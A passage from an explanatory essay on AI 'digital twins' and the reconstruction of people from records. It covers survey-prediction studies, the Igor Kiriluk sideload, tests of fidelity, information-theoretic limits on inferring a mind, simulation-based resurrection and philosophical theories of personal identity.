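The average imitation misses by 1, 3, 2, 2 and 0 points, or 1.6 on average, which is 84% accuracy on a ten-point scale. Its ratings also have a correlation of 0.8 with Anna's, because nearly everyone prefers dogs to forms. But it would give the same ratings for anyone else. The exaggerating imitation misses by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 0 points, which is also 84% accuracy, but it correctly shows that Anna likes olives and opera more than most people do and camping less.

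Subtracting the average from every number shows the difference. Anna's own deviations, which anyone who missed her would care about, are +1, +3, −2, +2 and 0. The average imitation predicts 0 every time, and the exaggerating one predicts +2, +5, −4, +5 and 0.

The Stanford study had a similar result when it asked whether a police officer may hit someone for using abusive language. Nearly everyone said no. The GPT-4o imitations were right 94% of the time, but the correlation between their answers and people's was −0.01, so they gave no indication of who the exceptions were.

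A much larger test at Columbia University found the same pattern. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to make "digital twins" of people from their answers to about 500 questions. The researchers then ran 19 new studies on the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. By the measure in Anna's example, the twins were 74.8% accurate, compared with 62.9% for random answers. Imitations given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as the full twins.

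For each outcome, Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship between the two, and 1 would be a perfect match. The average was about 0.2. Detailed information improved the correlation. For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, it rose from 0.105 with demographic facts to 0.555 with full information. Accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%, so it reflected neither the weak correlation at the start nor the size of the improvement.

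The results in the later journal version are no more favorable. According to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the researchers found the twins only slightly more accurate than a generic chatbot persona.

### Why more detail helps so little

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared the average answer with language models' predictions on four public datasets. The last column shows how much of the variation between people the model's predictions could explain after the average is subtracted, as in Anna's case.

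| Dataset | Model | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation between people explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Earlier survey of the same group | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Survey from the 2016 US election | GPT-3 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

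The average answer did better than the models every time. The comparison was slightly unfair, because calculating the average requires other people's answers to the same question, which the models didn't have. The last column doesn't have this problem, and its figures are low.

Low figures would be unavoidable if people answered partly at random. Ahn and colleagues could estimate how much of the variation was random because 2,058 people in the earlier survey had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 39% of the variation didn't persist between the two times. Another 6% came from some people's stable habit of giving higher or lower answers to everything. The remaining 55% was stable and specific to both a person and a question, like Anna's liking for olives. The language model captured about a tenth of this part, whereas people's own earlier answers captured 58%.

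Imitations improved with more information about the person, but from a very low starting point. In the Columbia data, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variation in answers with no personal information, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with all the personal information. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning made the spread of answers more realistic but captured even less of what was specific to each person. A model can therefore produce a believable range of opinions but assign them to the wrong people.

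The models did much better when the record contained something close to the question. On ten questions about support for policies, the person-specific signal in the model's predictions captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation, compared with 0.4 points on 29 other questions. The Stanford data show a similar pattern. In a test on 100 participants with GPT-4o, survey-based imitations matched 64% of answers when the researchers withheld only the question they were asking, and 60% when they withheld the whole block of related questions. This probably explains part of the gap between the Stanford and Columbia results, since Columbia's new studies often asked about things that the earlier questions hadn't covered.

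In some cases, extra detail may make imitations *less* distinct. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) invented personas and gradually added attributes to them, from age and gender to education, decision-making style and background. They measured the activity inside several models as the models answered questions as each persona, and used it to calculate how far apart the personas were. As they added attributes, the average distance in Qwen-72B fell by nearly 60%, from 14.38 to 5.90. They found similar declines in Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.2-90B, and called the effect *persona manifold collapse*.

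Predictions of behaviour also got worse with more detail. In marketing tasks, personas with only an age and a gender predicted people's responses with 61.8% accuracy. Accuracy was 52.7% with detailed customer profiles written by software and 50.7% with those written by experts. But these personas represented types of people, so nobody could check them against a particular person. A label such as "cautious decision-maker" is also much vaguer than two hours of someone talking about their life. The result is a good reason to distrust long invented biographies, but the Stanford study, where more detail helped, is better evidence about real records.

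Another problem is that language models give answers that are too well informed and too neatly reasoned. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on the earlier survey that Ahn and colleagues used. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and most correlations across people were still below 0.3. One task was meant to show how an irrelevant number sways people's guesses about how many African countries there are, but twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer (54) 99.95% of the time. In another task, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but at most 9.4% of the twins did so in any model for which Zhang and Ma give a figure. To imitate someone well, a model would also have to reproduce their ignorance and bad reasoning, which people seldom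 include when they list facts about themselves.

Stronger models now exist than any that produced these results, and they might infer more from the same record. But they still couldn't infer Anna's view of olives from information that has no connection with it.

### The recreation of Igor Kiriluk

Igor Kiriluk was a Russian computational scientist and a transhumanist, someone who hopes technology will overcome human limits, including death. He died suddenly in September 2022, aged 47, and the cryonics company KrioRus preserved his brain. In January 2026 his closest friend, Sergey Kamenev, dreamed that a digital Igor had called him and suggested celebrating his birthday. An acquaintance who had long wanted to model a dead person took the dream as a signal and started building a digital Igor.

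The builder had about 4,000 pages of material on Kiriluk, including roughly 2,000 pages of private messages and 1,300 of scientific publications. Kiriluk's mother contributed memories, recordings and photographs. There were only two long videos and no diaries. The builder calls the result a sideload, although Kiriluk could never correct it.

The builder told Claude Code, an AI programming agent, to play Kiriluk, and corrected it repeatedly. Claude Code wrote most of the software, which grew to about 31,000 lines. Before each reply, more than 25 small programs run in turn. Some search his records and the memory of past conversations. Others choose his mood, a bodily complaint, or whether he feels like answering. Claude then plans the reply, Gemini drafts it, and Claude edits the draft. On its own, Claude wrote too cleanly to sound like Kiriluk, while Gemini drifted out of character.

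The imitation also restarts itself regularly, without waiting for a message, to decide what to do next. It has written articles and a seminar plan. It inhabits a virtual garden because Kiriluk was interested in "paradise engineering", and an image generator shows him there after each reply. It can exchange messages with imitations of Leo Tolstoy and of Roman Mazurenko, who died in 2015. In its first 22 days it had more than 740 conversation sessions. Running it costs a little over $100 a month.

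Kamenev wrote that the imitation "conveys the style, slang, and area of interests with high accuracy." The builder reports that a few close friends "feel him", and Kiriluk's mother treats the imitation as her son. Other people reacted badly, mostly because of their Christianity or their beliefs about consciousness. Kiriluk's mother gave permission, and the builder guessed that Kiriluk would have agreed, but a guess is a weak basis for consent. Nobody has studied how the imitation affects the people mourning him.

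The imitation often forgets things and repeats itself about Kiriluk's unfinished doctoral thesis. An early version would accept that one of his articles had been published, then say in a later conversation that he should finish it. To fix this, Claude Code added a file of current facts that overrides the older records. Replies take three to five minutes, and someone has to correct errors by hand every day.

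The imitation's remarks about itself are only loosely connected to anything Kiriluk felt. In a blog post, it wrote that its legs itched and its blood sugar spiked. One of the small programs picks such complaints partly at random, and after mentioning blood sugar it must wait 25 messages before mentioning it again. The imitation also wrote that it had no idea where its cat came from, though Kiriluk's mother had asked the builder to add one. Using the words a person would use is very weak evidence of experience, as with a chatbot that has learned to say "ouch".

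A friend's recognition doesn't prove much either. Kamenev had literally dreamed of this imitation, and he knew whom it was supposed to be. Thousands of pages of messages and articles supply a person's style, slang and interests, and language models copy style well. A friend can also use his own memories of Kiriluk to interpret an ambiguous reply. Nobody reported a comparison with, say, an imitation of another Moscow transhumanist of the same age. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of what the friends recognised was particular to Kiriluk and how much was common in his circle.

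### Three questions that tests can answer

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, leaves consciousness aside and asks what an observer could find out about an AI "personality clone". He thinks that people who ask whether it is the same person are mixing up three questions:

- **Fidelity to the person:** Does it behave like this particular person and not like someone else?
- **Human-likeness:** Can anyone tell it apart from *some* human being?
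- **Individuality:** Does it behave like an individual with a life of its own, in which events have lasting consequences that it cannot undo?

A system can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A chatbot playing a fictional barman may seem fully human without resembling anyone in particular. An imitation can match a woman's questionnaire answers and still misrepresent her over a month of conversation. The Stanford and Columbia studies tested fidelity, but only on questionnaires, games and experiments. Kiriluk's friends judged it informally, and none of this work tested individuality.

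To measure fidelity or human-likeness, Brunet proposes asking a judge to tell the original from the copy. If *p* is the proportion of correct choices, the copy's score is

1 − |2*p* − 1|

The copy scores 1 if the judge can only guess, and so is right half the time. It scores 0.5 if the judge is right 75% of the time. If the judge is right only 10% of the time, the copy scores 0.2, because a judge who consistently picks the wrong one can still tell them apart.

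How accurate an imitation seems depends on who judges it, for how long, and over how many exchanges. A stranger might accept an imitation that a colleague would doubt and a wife would reject within a minute. Ten exchanges over six months can show that nothing new is happening to the copy, while ten thousand in a week can reveal that it contradicts itself. Anyone who claims that a copy is "indistinguishable" from someone should therefore specify who judged it and how it was tested.

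Individuality is harder to test. Brunet suggests looking for caution, commitment and signs of wear over a long period. He conjectures that a copy will eventually lack these if its owner can reset it and it has information about this that affects its behaviour. For example, an imitation that could delete yesterday's quarrel from its memory would have less reason to apologise for it. Brunet accepts that the conjecture would fail if a system could easily fake these signs.

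Another difficulty is that the person would have changed over time had they lived. Nobody knows what Kiriluk would have said in 2026, and he might have answered the same question differently on different days. Brunet therefore thinks a copy should match the range of things the person might have said, with the right probabilities, rather than one exact course of events. But someone who has died cannot give new answers to show what that range was.

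A fairer test of the Kiriluk imitation is still possible. Its builder could remove a few hundred of Kiriluk's real replies from the records before making a new version. Friends who had never seen those replies would then compare each one with two others to the same message, one from the new imitation and one from an imitation of somebody similar, without knowing which was which. If they could not pick out the real reply but could easily reject the one from the imitation of the similar man, the new imitation would have captured something particular to Kiriluk. The test would still cover only the kinds of things he wrote to other people.

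## Inferring a whole mind from incomplete records

To rebuild Einstein from his papers, an AI would have to infer the mind that produced them. Many different minds could have produced the same papers. However intelligent the AI was, it could at most work out how probable each of those minds is, given the records and all its knowledge of human brains.

The rule for doing this is Bayes' theorem:

P(mind | records) = P(records | mind) × P(mind) / P(records)

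The left side is the probability that someone had a certain mind, given the surviving records. To calculate it, the AI multiplies the chance that such a mind would have left these records by P(mind), which is how common such minds are among similar people. It then divides by P(records) so that the probabilities of all the candidate minds add up to 1.

Suppose that a woman called Clara spent every summer by the sea and, as far as her letters and photographs show, never went into the water. The AI considers three explanations, with invented numbers:

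| Explanation | How common it is | Chance of never going in | Probability given the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never learned to swim | 20% | 90% | 61% |
| She nearly drowned as a child | 5% | 80% | 14% |
| Neither | 75% | 10% | 25% |

A more intelligent AI might find a clue in the photographs that a human would miss. But if nothing else Clara left behind bears on whether she learned to swim, more intelligence won't help, and a copy who never learned has a 39% chance of being wrong.

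If the AI always chose the most likely answer, it would also produce an oddly typical person. If there were 1,000 possible quirks, each found in one person in ten and none leaving a trace, most people would have about 100 of them. But the best guess about any single quirk would be that Clara lacked it, so a copy made of best guesses would have none. The AI could give the copy 100 quirks at random, but on average only ten of them would be Clara's.

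### How much information a life gives off

One way to estimate how much the AI would have to guess is to compare the information in a person's behaviour with the information in their brain. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so 20 bits are enough to pick one thing out of about a million.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in very different activities, such as playing the video game StarCraft (10 bits a second) and memorising a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded (11.8). At 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, 80 years of behaviour comes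 to about 17 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes.

Zheng and Meister use a round figure of 10¹⁴ synapses for the brain. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated that the strength of one synapse can store about 4.7 bits. They compared pairs of synapses in a rat's hippocampus that joined the same two nerve fibres. Both synapses in a pair had the same history of activity, so any difference in size indicates how imprecisely a synapse stores information. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) later distinguished 24 sizes of synapse and estimated a range of 4.1 to 4.59 bits. Multiplying 10¹⁴ by 4.7 bits gives about 59 terabytes, 28,000 times as much as the lifetime of behaviour.

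The figure for behaviour is debatable because it includes only what matters to the task. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist hits each key, for instance, though this might tell an AI that she was angry. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called their findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University (2025), but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. For an extreme case, Sandberg (2012), in *How many persons can there be*, imagined someone twitching each of their 639 or so muscles ten times a second. If each possible twitch counts as one bit, the totals are:

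| What counts as behaviour | Bits per second | Total over 80 years | How many times larger the 59 terabytes are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 10 | 2 gigabytes | 28,000 |
| Speech, at the highest rate Zheng and Meister list | 39 | 8 gigabytes | 7,000 |
| Every muscle twitching independently | 6,390 | 1.3 terabytes | 44 |

Real records would contain far less. People rarely perform at their limit, and they type only 51 words a minute on average (The New York Times, 2024). They also repeat themselves, and Sandberg points out that seeing someone's nervous tic for the tenth time reveals very little. Igor Kiriluk left about 4,000 pages, which contain little more than a megabyte, assuming 2,500 characters a page and one bit per character.

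### What the gap shows

If the strengths of synapses varied independently, nobody could work them all out from behaviour, because the records hold 17 billion bits and the synapses hold 470 trillion. Ten bits of records can distinguish only 1,024 cases, so if there were a million possible minds, about a thousand would fit each set of records, and no reasoning could tell them apart. The number of brains that would fit 17 billion bits of records is vastly larger.

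But synapses don't vary independently, and many differences between them may not matter. Zheng and Meister's own synapse figure is 50 terabytes, which they call a vast overestimate of what a brain stores. They describe kittens raised among vertical stripes, which reorganised part of the wiring in the kittens' visual cortex. The kittens had learned only that edges lie within about 40 degrees of each other instead of anywhere in 180 degrees. However many synapses changed, the kittens had learned log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

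Zheng and Meister therefore estimate how much information could ever get into a brain. The genome holds at most 0.8 gigabytes. Someone who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would add less than 4 gigabytes. The total is about 5 gigabytes, only two and a half times the information in a lifetime of behaviour. Gwern Branwen's essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces an even lower estimate, made by the psychologist Thomas Landauer in 1986. Landauer tested how much people remembered of texts and pictures, and estimated that a person gains about 1.4 billion bits of memory in 70 years. A complete record of behaviour would contain 12 times as many bits.

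These lower estimates leave out chance. Sandberg notes that genes specify rather little of the brain's wiring, which forms partly at random in the womb. Babies already have different personalities. Nobody knows how much this random variation affects who someone becomes.

Sandberg tried to allow for irrelevant differences by assuming that two brains that share 90% of their connections belong to the same person. With 10¹⁵ synapses, this only reduces the information needed from 23 million billion bits to 20 million billion. At 10,000 useful bits a second, a person would need more than 63,000 years to reveal that much. But two brains could differ in most of their connections and still do nearly the same things, just as two programmers can write different code for the same job. Sandberg's calculation is therefore a strong argument against recovering a person's wiring, but a much weaker one against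 recovering their memories and character. If personality alone were enough, he notes, it would take only about 33 bits to record five traits to the nearest 1%, though two people with the same scores could have different languages, politics and memories.

Gaps in the records matter for Chalmers's argument about consciousness, which requires a copy to match a brain part by part. An AI reconstructing Einstein could choose the unknown synapses so that they made a working human brain. The copy would then have the same organisation as a brain that a living person could have had, so the argument would support the claim that the copy is conscious. It wouldn't support the claim that coffee tastes to the copy as it did to Einstein, because his synapses may have been different.

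### Recovering a hidden network

Having enough bits in total doesn't guarantee having the right ones. Murphy, Lizotte and colleagues (2025), in *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks*, studied a simpler problem, in which the AI's task is to work out which nodes of a network have links between them by watching the nodes' activity. They show that every method has the same limit:

I(true network; reconstructed network) ≤ I(true network; activity)

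Here I(A; B), called mutual information, is the average number of bits someone learns about A by finding out B. If the activity contains only half the information needed to identify the network, no algorithm can recover more than half.

Murphy and colleagues tested this on simulated networks with 100 nodes and 250 links, recording every node for 500 steps. In one test, an infection spread from node to node along the links. Even a method given the exact rules of the infection made mistakes at every infection rate. Yet each recording contained 50,000 yes-or-no values, about 35 times the number of bits needed to specify one of these networks (about 1,400). They attribute the mistakes to noise and *degeneracy*, which means that different networks can produce similar activity.

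An AI reconstructing a person would be in a worse position. It would have records only of what the person did with their muscles, with no data from the neurons themselves, and it might not know the exact rules that neurons follow. In another test, Murphy and colleagues gave their method a wrong rule, under which nodes influenced one another more strongly than they really did. As they exaggerated this influence further, the method's confidence in its answer rose while its accuracy fell. An AI with a slightly mistaken theory of the brain could similarly have high confidence in an inaccurate reconstruction of Einstein.

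### What knowledge of human brains can fill in

Chalmers hopes that limited records will reveal a lot about a person's mind because human beings share a common plan. In terms of Bayes' theorem, he is relying on the prior, P(mind). If very few of the conceivable minds are human, a few clues might greatly narrow the possibilities. He says that with extensive video and detailed brain images, a superintelligence might in principle get close to a functional isomorph.

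We can infer the missing parts of a record when the surviving parts and general knowledge make them predictable. An English speaker can restore most of the vowels in an old letter even if damp has destroyed them all, but knowing how telephone numbers work in general is almost no help in restoring three lost digits of one.

Much of a mind can probably be inferred without a record of it, like the vowels missing from a sentence. Branwen quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who notes that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but lives for only about 10⁹ seconds. Hinton infers that it must learn a lot just by finding patterns in what it perceives. Branwen adds that everyone perceives a similar world, so much of what they learn should be similar too. An AI recreating Einstein wouldn't need his letters to know that he could recognise a face or expected a dropped cup to fall.

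Individual differences are also partly predictable. Branwen cites twin studies of thousands of traits in which genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people on average, and shared family environment for another 17%. The AI could therefore infer something about traits such as height and intelligence from a DNA sample, but DNA doesn't record memories, such as the name of someone's first teacher.

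How much of a mind can be inferred from incomplete records depends on how closely its features are connected. The blog post *AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)* describes two possibilities. Features that seem unrelated might be so closely connected that each scrap of information rules out a huge number of people, or there might be so many independent features that most would remain unknown. Today's language models capture only about a tenth of what is stable and specific to a person in survey answers. This fits the second possibility, but a better model might find connections that they miss.

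People who hope to be reconstructed should therefore record details that nobody could guess. Branwen estimates that writing a diary for ten minutes a day for 60 years would produce less than two megabytes. An entry about a private joke would help the AI more than another hour of video of the person walking to work.

### Simulating the past

Another proposal, from Cannell's *Resurrection through simulation* (2012), is to simulate part of the Earth's past and force the simulation to agree with all the surviving evidence, mainly scanned brains and the future internet. Cannell argues that this would bring people back to the extent that the simulation retraces what they thought and felt, though it would also recreate their suffering.

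In the process Turchin describes, an AI collects every available trace of the past, including writing, video, brain scans and DNA from graves, furniture and soil. It then starts a simulation from known conditions and steers it towards known events, so that Homer, for example, writes the *Iliad*. People who left almost no trace become background characters or get randomly generated minds. When anyone dies in the simulation, the AI saves the state of their mind, and it later wakes everyone in a simulated afterlife.

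One reason to simulate everyone together is that evidence about one person is often evidence about others. In Turchin's example, an AI that learns a town had a tower can infer that all the townspeople knew about it. Similarly, a letter from Clara to her sister limits what both of them could have been thinking that week. Simulating one life would also require simulating parts of hundreds or thousands of others, so doing this separately for each person would be wasteful.

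The difficult part is steering the simulation to match the evidence. Left to run freely, it would almost never do so. One page of a letter contains about 2,500 bits, so a simulated writer producing ordinary English would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁵⁰ chance of writing the same page. The AI would have to adjust the writer's mind until the real letter came out. But many adjustments would work, and choosing among them is the original problem of inferring a mind from incomplete records. Simulation is a way of calculating which minds are probable, but it adds no evidence. Its advantage is that each simulated mind would be coherent, with memories that fit its life and skills it had practised.

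Chaos is a common objection to this plan. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, it grows a thousandfold in ten days and a billionfold in thirty, which is roughly why nobody can forecast the weather months ahead. Cannell replies that the AI would be simulating a past it already knows something about, so it could follow likely paths and fill in the details.

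Meteorologists reconstruct past weather by running a model and repeatedly correcting it with old readings from weather stations. The corrections stop errors from growing without limit, but they work best where there were plenty of stations. A person's letters and recordings could be used to correct a simulated mind in the same way. In the weeks between two letters, though, the simulation's thoughts could drift far from the person's and still lead it to write the same second letter.

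Another objection is that the AI would have to run physics backwards, which would require the exact state of every atom on Earth and every photon that has left it. Cannell answers that this is only the crudest method and that a mind takes vastly less information to specify than a planet. That is true, but it doesn't show that the information about a particular mind has survived. Turchin accepts that some of it hasn't, which leaves more than one past consistent with all the remaining evidence. He says we will never know whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father, or whether "that girl" really had a crush on you.

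Turchin thinks this uncertainty grows exponentially as we go further back. If every year of someone's life contained ten yes-or-no facts that left no trace, one year would have 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, possible versions, and ten years would have 2¹⁰⁰. In practice, the loss is much less regular, and a medieval king may have left more evidence than a farm worker who died in 1900. Cannell expects simulated people to become more accurate towards the present, and completely accurate once someone preserves and scans a brain. But people with scanned brains don't need this method, and it works worst for most of the people who do.

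### How close is close enough?

Cannell thinks that even an approximate recreation of a person is a partial success, and the closer the better. *AI Reading Group Thoughts (2/?)* reports a similar opinion from one participant, Scott, who expected that accounts from acquaintances and an online journal would let a superintelligence get close enough. He compared the remaining differences to those between himself today and himself yesterday.

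The comparison sets a high standard. At 10 bits a second, a person takes in at most about 72 kilobytes in a waking day, or one part in 70,000 of Zheng and Meister's 5 gigabytes. If an AI got 99% of those 5 gigabytes right, the 50 megabytes it got wrong would equal almost two years of learning. People change over two years and still think of themselves as the same person, so even an error that large might seem acceptable.

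But errors in a reconstruction are different from ordinary changes. In two years, Clara would learn new things, forget others, and perhaps change her mind because of something that happened to her. She would not usually start remembering a different first love or a brother she never had. Two copies could have the same number of wrong bits even if one had only forgotten a thousand lunches and the other remembered the wrong childhood.

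Another participant, Kelsey, thought that a map of the brain's connections would be enough even if the AI had to guess the rest. At worst, Kelsey thought, the person might wake as if from a strange dream or drug trip, and their underlying tendencies would then return them to normal. This is plausible if the errors are in temporary states, such as the levels of chemicals in the brain. The argument doesn't apply when the AI has only the person's letters, because it then has to guess the underlying tendencies too.

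One commenter on the post could still picture people he had seen at the gym the day before, and doubted that anyone could recover their faces from his online traces and his friends' memories. Another replied that he wouldn't mind waking up without many such minor memories. Branwen goes further and asks how a memory someone can hardly recall could be crucial to who they are. If a forgotten event did matter, he argues, its effects will be visible. For example, a person whose parents' abuse left them unable to form relationships will have had no relationships, and the AI can copy the inability without knowing about the abuse.

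A mind is hard to infer from records because different causes can have the same effect. A person may have had no relationships because of abuse, because of shyness or because they preferred to be alone, and these would lead to different feelings and to different behaviour in new situations. Clara's summers on the beach are a similar case. Some important thoughts, such as an opinion that someone never had a reason to mention, may have had no visible effects. In a comment on his own post, Cannell suggests that the inner voice contains some of the most important information about a person in very compact form, which may well be true, but nobody recorded that voice.

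If a copy of Clara were wrong only about things she never told her friends, they would have no reason to complain. The copy wouldn't notice the error either, because it would have nothing to compare its memories with. Turchin proposes that a copy has the right identity if it could not tell from the inside whether it was the copy or the original, *even if* it could compare the two. By this test, a wrong private memory counts against the copy, because a comparison would reveal it. For anyone who wants their own mind to survive, this seems a better standard than whether anyone notices the error, since an unnoticed error can still be a loss.

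The AI could avoid inventing a childhood accident for Clara by leaving a gap in her memory. People live with large gaps already, since hardly anyone remembers being two. But the AI would have to decide whether she is afraid of the water, because a copy standing on a beach will either be afraid or not.

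## Whether the copy would be the same person

Suppose the AI copies Clara's mind exactly. The copy is conscious, remembers the same summers by the sea and feels about the water as Clara did. This doesn't settle whether the copy is Clara or a new woman who mistakenly believes she is Clara.

The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by imagining a teletransporter. A traveller on Earth presses a button. A scanner records the exact state of all his cells while destroying them, a radio signal carries the record to Mars, and a machine there builds a replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has the cut the traveller got shaving that morning. In Parfit's second version, a newer scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks by intercom to his replica, who promises to look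 after his family and finish his book. The traveller seems to travel to Mars in the first version and to die in the second, even though the replicas are exactly alike.

### Four theories of personal identity

John Locke started the modern debate in the seventeenth century. The philosopher Alex Byrne notes that Locke believed in a Christian afterlife but doubted that we reach it because an immaterial soul outlasts the body. Locke instead tied identity to a person's consciousness of their past. He thought that if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the prince's memories with it, the person in that body would be the prince.

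Thomas Reid replied with the case of an old general who remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer but has forgotten being flogged as a boy, which the officer still remembered. If memory makes people identical, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. Modern *psychological theories* avoid this by using overlapping chains, which link the general to the boy through the officer even though the general has no direct memory of the boy's life.

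Psychological theorists disagree about uploading. Weber's *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* distinguishes a wide version of the theory from a narrow one. On the wide version, the later mind can get its memories and character from the earlier one by any causal route, so the man on Mars can be the traveller. On the narrow version, which Weber considers the standard view, the same brain or other mental hardware must persist, so the traveller dies.

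*Biological theories* hold that a person survives only if a certain organism, or its brain, survives. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson points out that people looking in a mirror see an animal exactly their own size. That animal was once a microscopic embryo, which no computer ever was. An animal can replace all its matter over the years, but Olson thinks no material thing can survive having all its matter replaced at once, so a dog couldn't be sent by telegraph, however detailed the message. A scan may leave the animal unharmed, injure it or scatter its atoms, but it doesn't turn the animal into information that can be sent elsewhere. The same is true of a brain, so Olson's conclusion holds whether we are animals or brains.

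The usual objection to the biological view is a case in which doctors remove and destroy every part of Clara except her brain, which they keep working normally. Her mental life would continue, so it seems that Clara would too, even though most of the animal would be gone. Some biological theorists reply that the organism itself survives as long as its brain does. This reply allows them to say that Clara survives, but it gives no reason to think that the man on Mars is the person who was copied.

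Robert Nozick proposed the *closest-continuer theory*, on which a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, provided it is close enough. He illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Suppose three members keep meeting in Istanbul and hear that all the others are dead. If that is true, they are right to call themselves the Vienna Circle. But if nine others have been meeting in America, the American group is the Vienna Circle and the three in Istanbul are mistaken. On this theory, the man on Mars is the traveller if the scanner destroyed the body on Earth, and someone new if it didn't.

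According to *further-fact theories*, personal identity is something beyond bodies, brains and psychological links. Someone who believes in souls might say that the man on Mars is the traveller only if the traveller's soul went with him. The view is attractive because each of us feels that the question "Will that be me?" must have a definite answer. The drawback is that nobody could find out the answer, because a perfect replica with the wrong soul would look and talk like the traveller.

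Parfit thought that the feeling that there must be a definite answer was misleading. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, explain his reasoning with teletransporters that make mistakes. A traveller whose favourite ice cream changes is still the same person. But if Angela Merkel stepped in and someone just like Donald Trump stepped out, Merkel would be gone. We can imagine a long series of cases between these extremes, each differing from the next by perhaps one cell, and Parfit couldn't believe that changing one cell would end Merkel's existence. He concluded that in the middle of the series, the question of whether the traveller is still Merkel is *empty*. Someone who knew everything about the traveller's cells, memories and character would have nothing left to discover, and would only have to choose whether to use the name "Merkel". A further-fact theorist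 can still insist that there is a sharp line and that we don't know where it is.

### The argument from nondestructive uploading

Chalmers gives one argument that uploading kills people and another that they survive it. In the pessimistic argument, technicians upload a man called Dave without harming his body. The original, BioDave, walks out of the laboratory, and the upload, DigiDave, wakes up in a computer.

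1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise fits how people would probably treat BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave would go home to Dave's house and friends, and most people would think he had a right to them because he is Dave. The second premise is plausible because the technicians make DigiDave in the same way in both cases, and it is hard to see how destroying a body in another room could turn DigiDave into Dave.

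A closest-continuer theorist rejects the second premise. If BioDave exists, he continues Dave more closely than DigiDave does, but if the scan destroys the body, DigiDave is the closest continuer. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. The being in the computer would be Dave, forty years old, if the scanner destroyed the body as planned, but a being with exactly the same thoughts in the same computer would be a few minutes old if it didn't. It is acceptable for the identity of a philosophical society to depend on such facts, but this is harder to believe about a person.

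Another option is to reject the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even though BioDave is alive. Bernard Williams raised a difficulty for this kind of view in the 1950s. He imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with the character and apparent memories of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. If this could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert. They can't both be Fawkes, because that would make Charles and Robert the same person, and neither has a better claim to be him. Williams concluded that Charles would not be Fawkes even if Robert had never changed.

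Many psychological theorists respond by adding a *non-branching* condition, under which a person survives only if exactly one later person continues their psychology. Olson points out that this would make nondestructive uploading fatal. BioDave, who has the original body, and DigiDave, the upload, both continue Dave's psychology, so neither is Dave, even if the scan felt no different from an MRI. Likewise, if Martians were scanning Olson now and building a copy on Mars, he would cease to exist in mid-sentence, and a new man with the same body would finish the sentence without noticing. A theorist could add that the one with the original body is the original person in such cases, but Olson asks why the body should matter here if people can survive ordinary uploading without it.

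### What matters in survival

Parfit accepted the logic of Williams's objection but denied that it should worry anyone. His argument uses *fission*. Some people have lost half their brain to surgery and lived on, so suppose that each half of a woman's brain could support her whole mental life:

1. If surgeons move one half into a new body and destroy the other half, she survives.
2. If they move both halves into separate bodies, she is related to each resulting woman just as she was to the single survivor in the first operation.
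3. The two women are not each other, and neither has a better claim to be her, so neither is her.
4. The only difference between the operations is that the second one has an extra survivor, and an extra survivor can't make the result as bad as death.
5. So she can lose her identity and still have everything that makes survival worth wanting.

She keeps what Parfit called *relation R*, which is psychological connectedness or continuity. *Connectedness* is the number and strength of direct links, such as remembering an experience or still having an intention. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections, like the one from the general back to the boy. Unlike identity, relation R can hold between one person and two others, and connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit thought that destruction and replication would be about as good as ordinary survival. He found this comforting, because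 before he changed his mind his life had "seemed like a glass tunnel" with darkness at the end.

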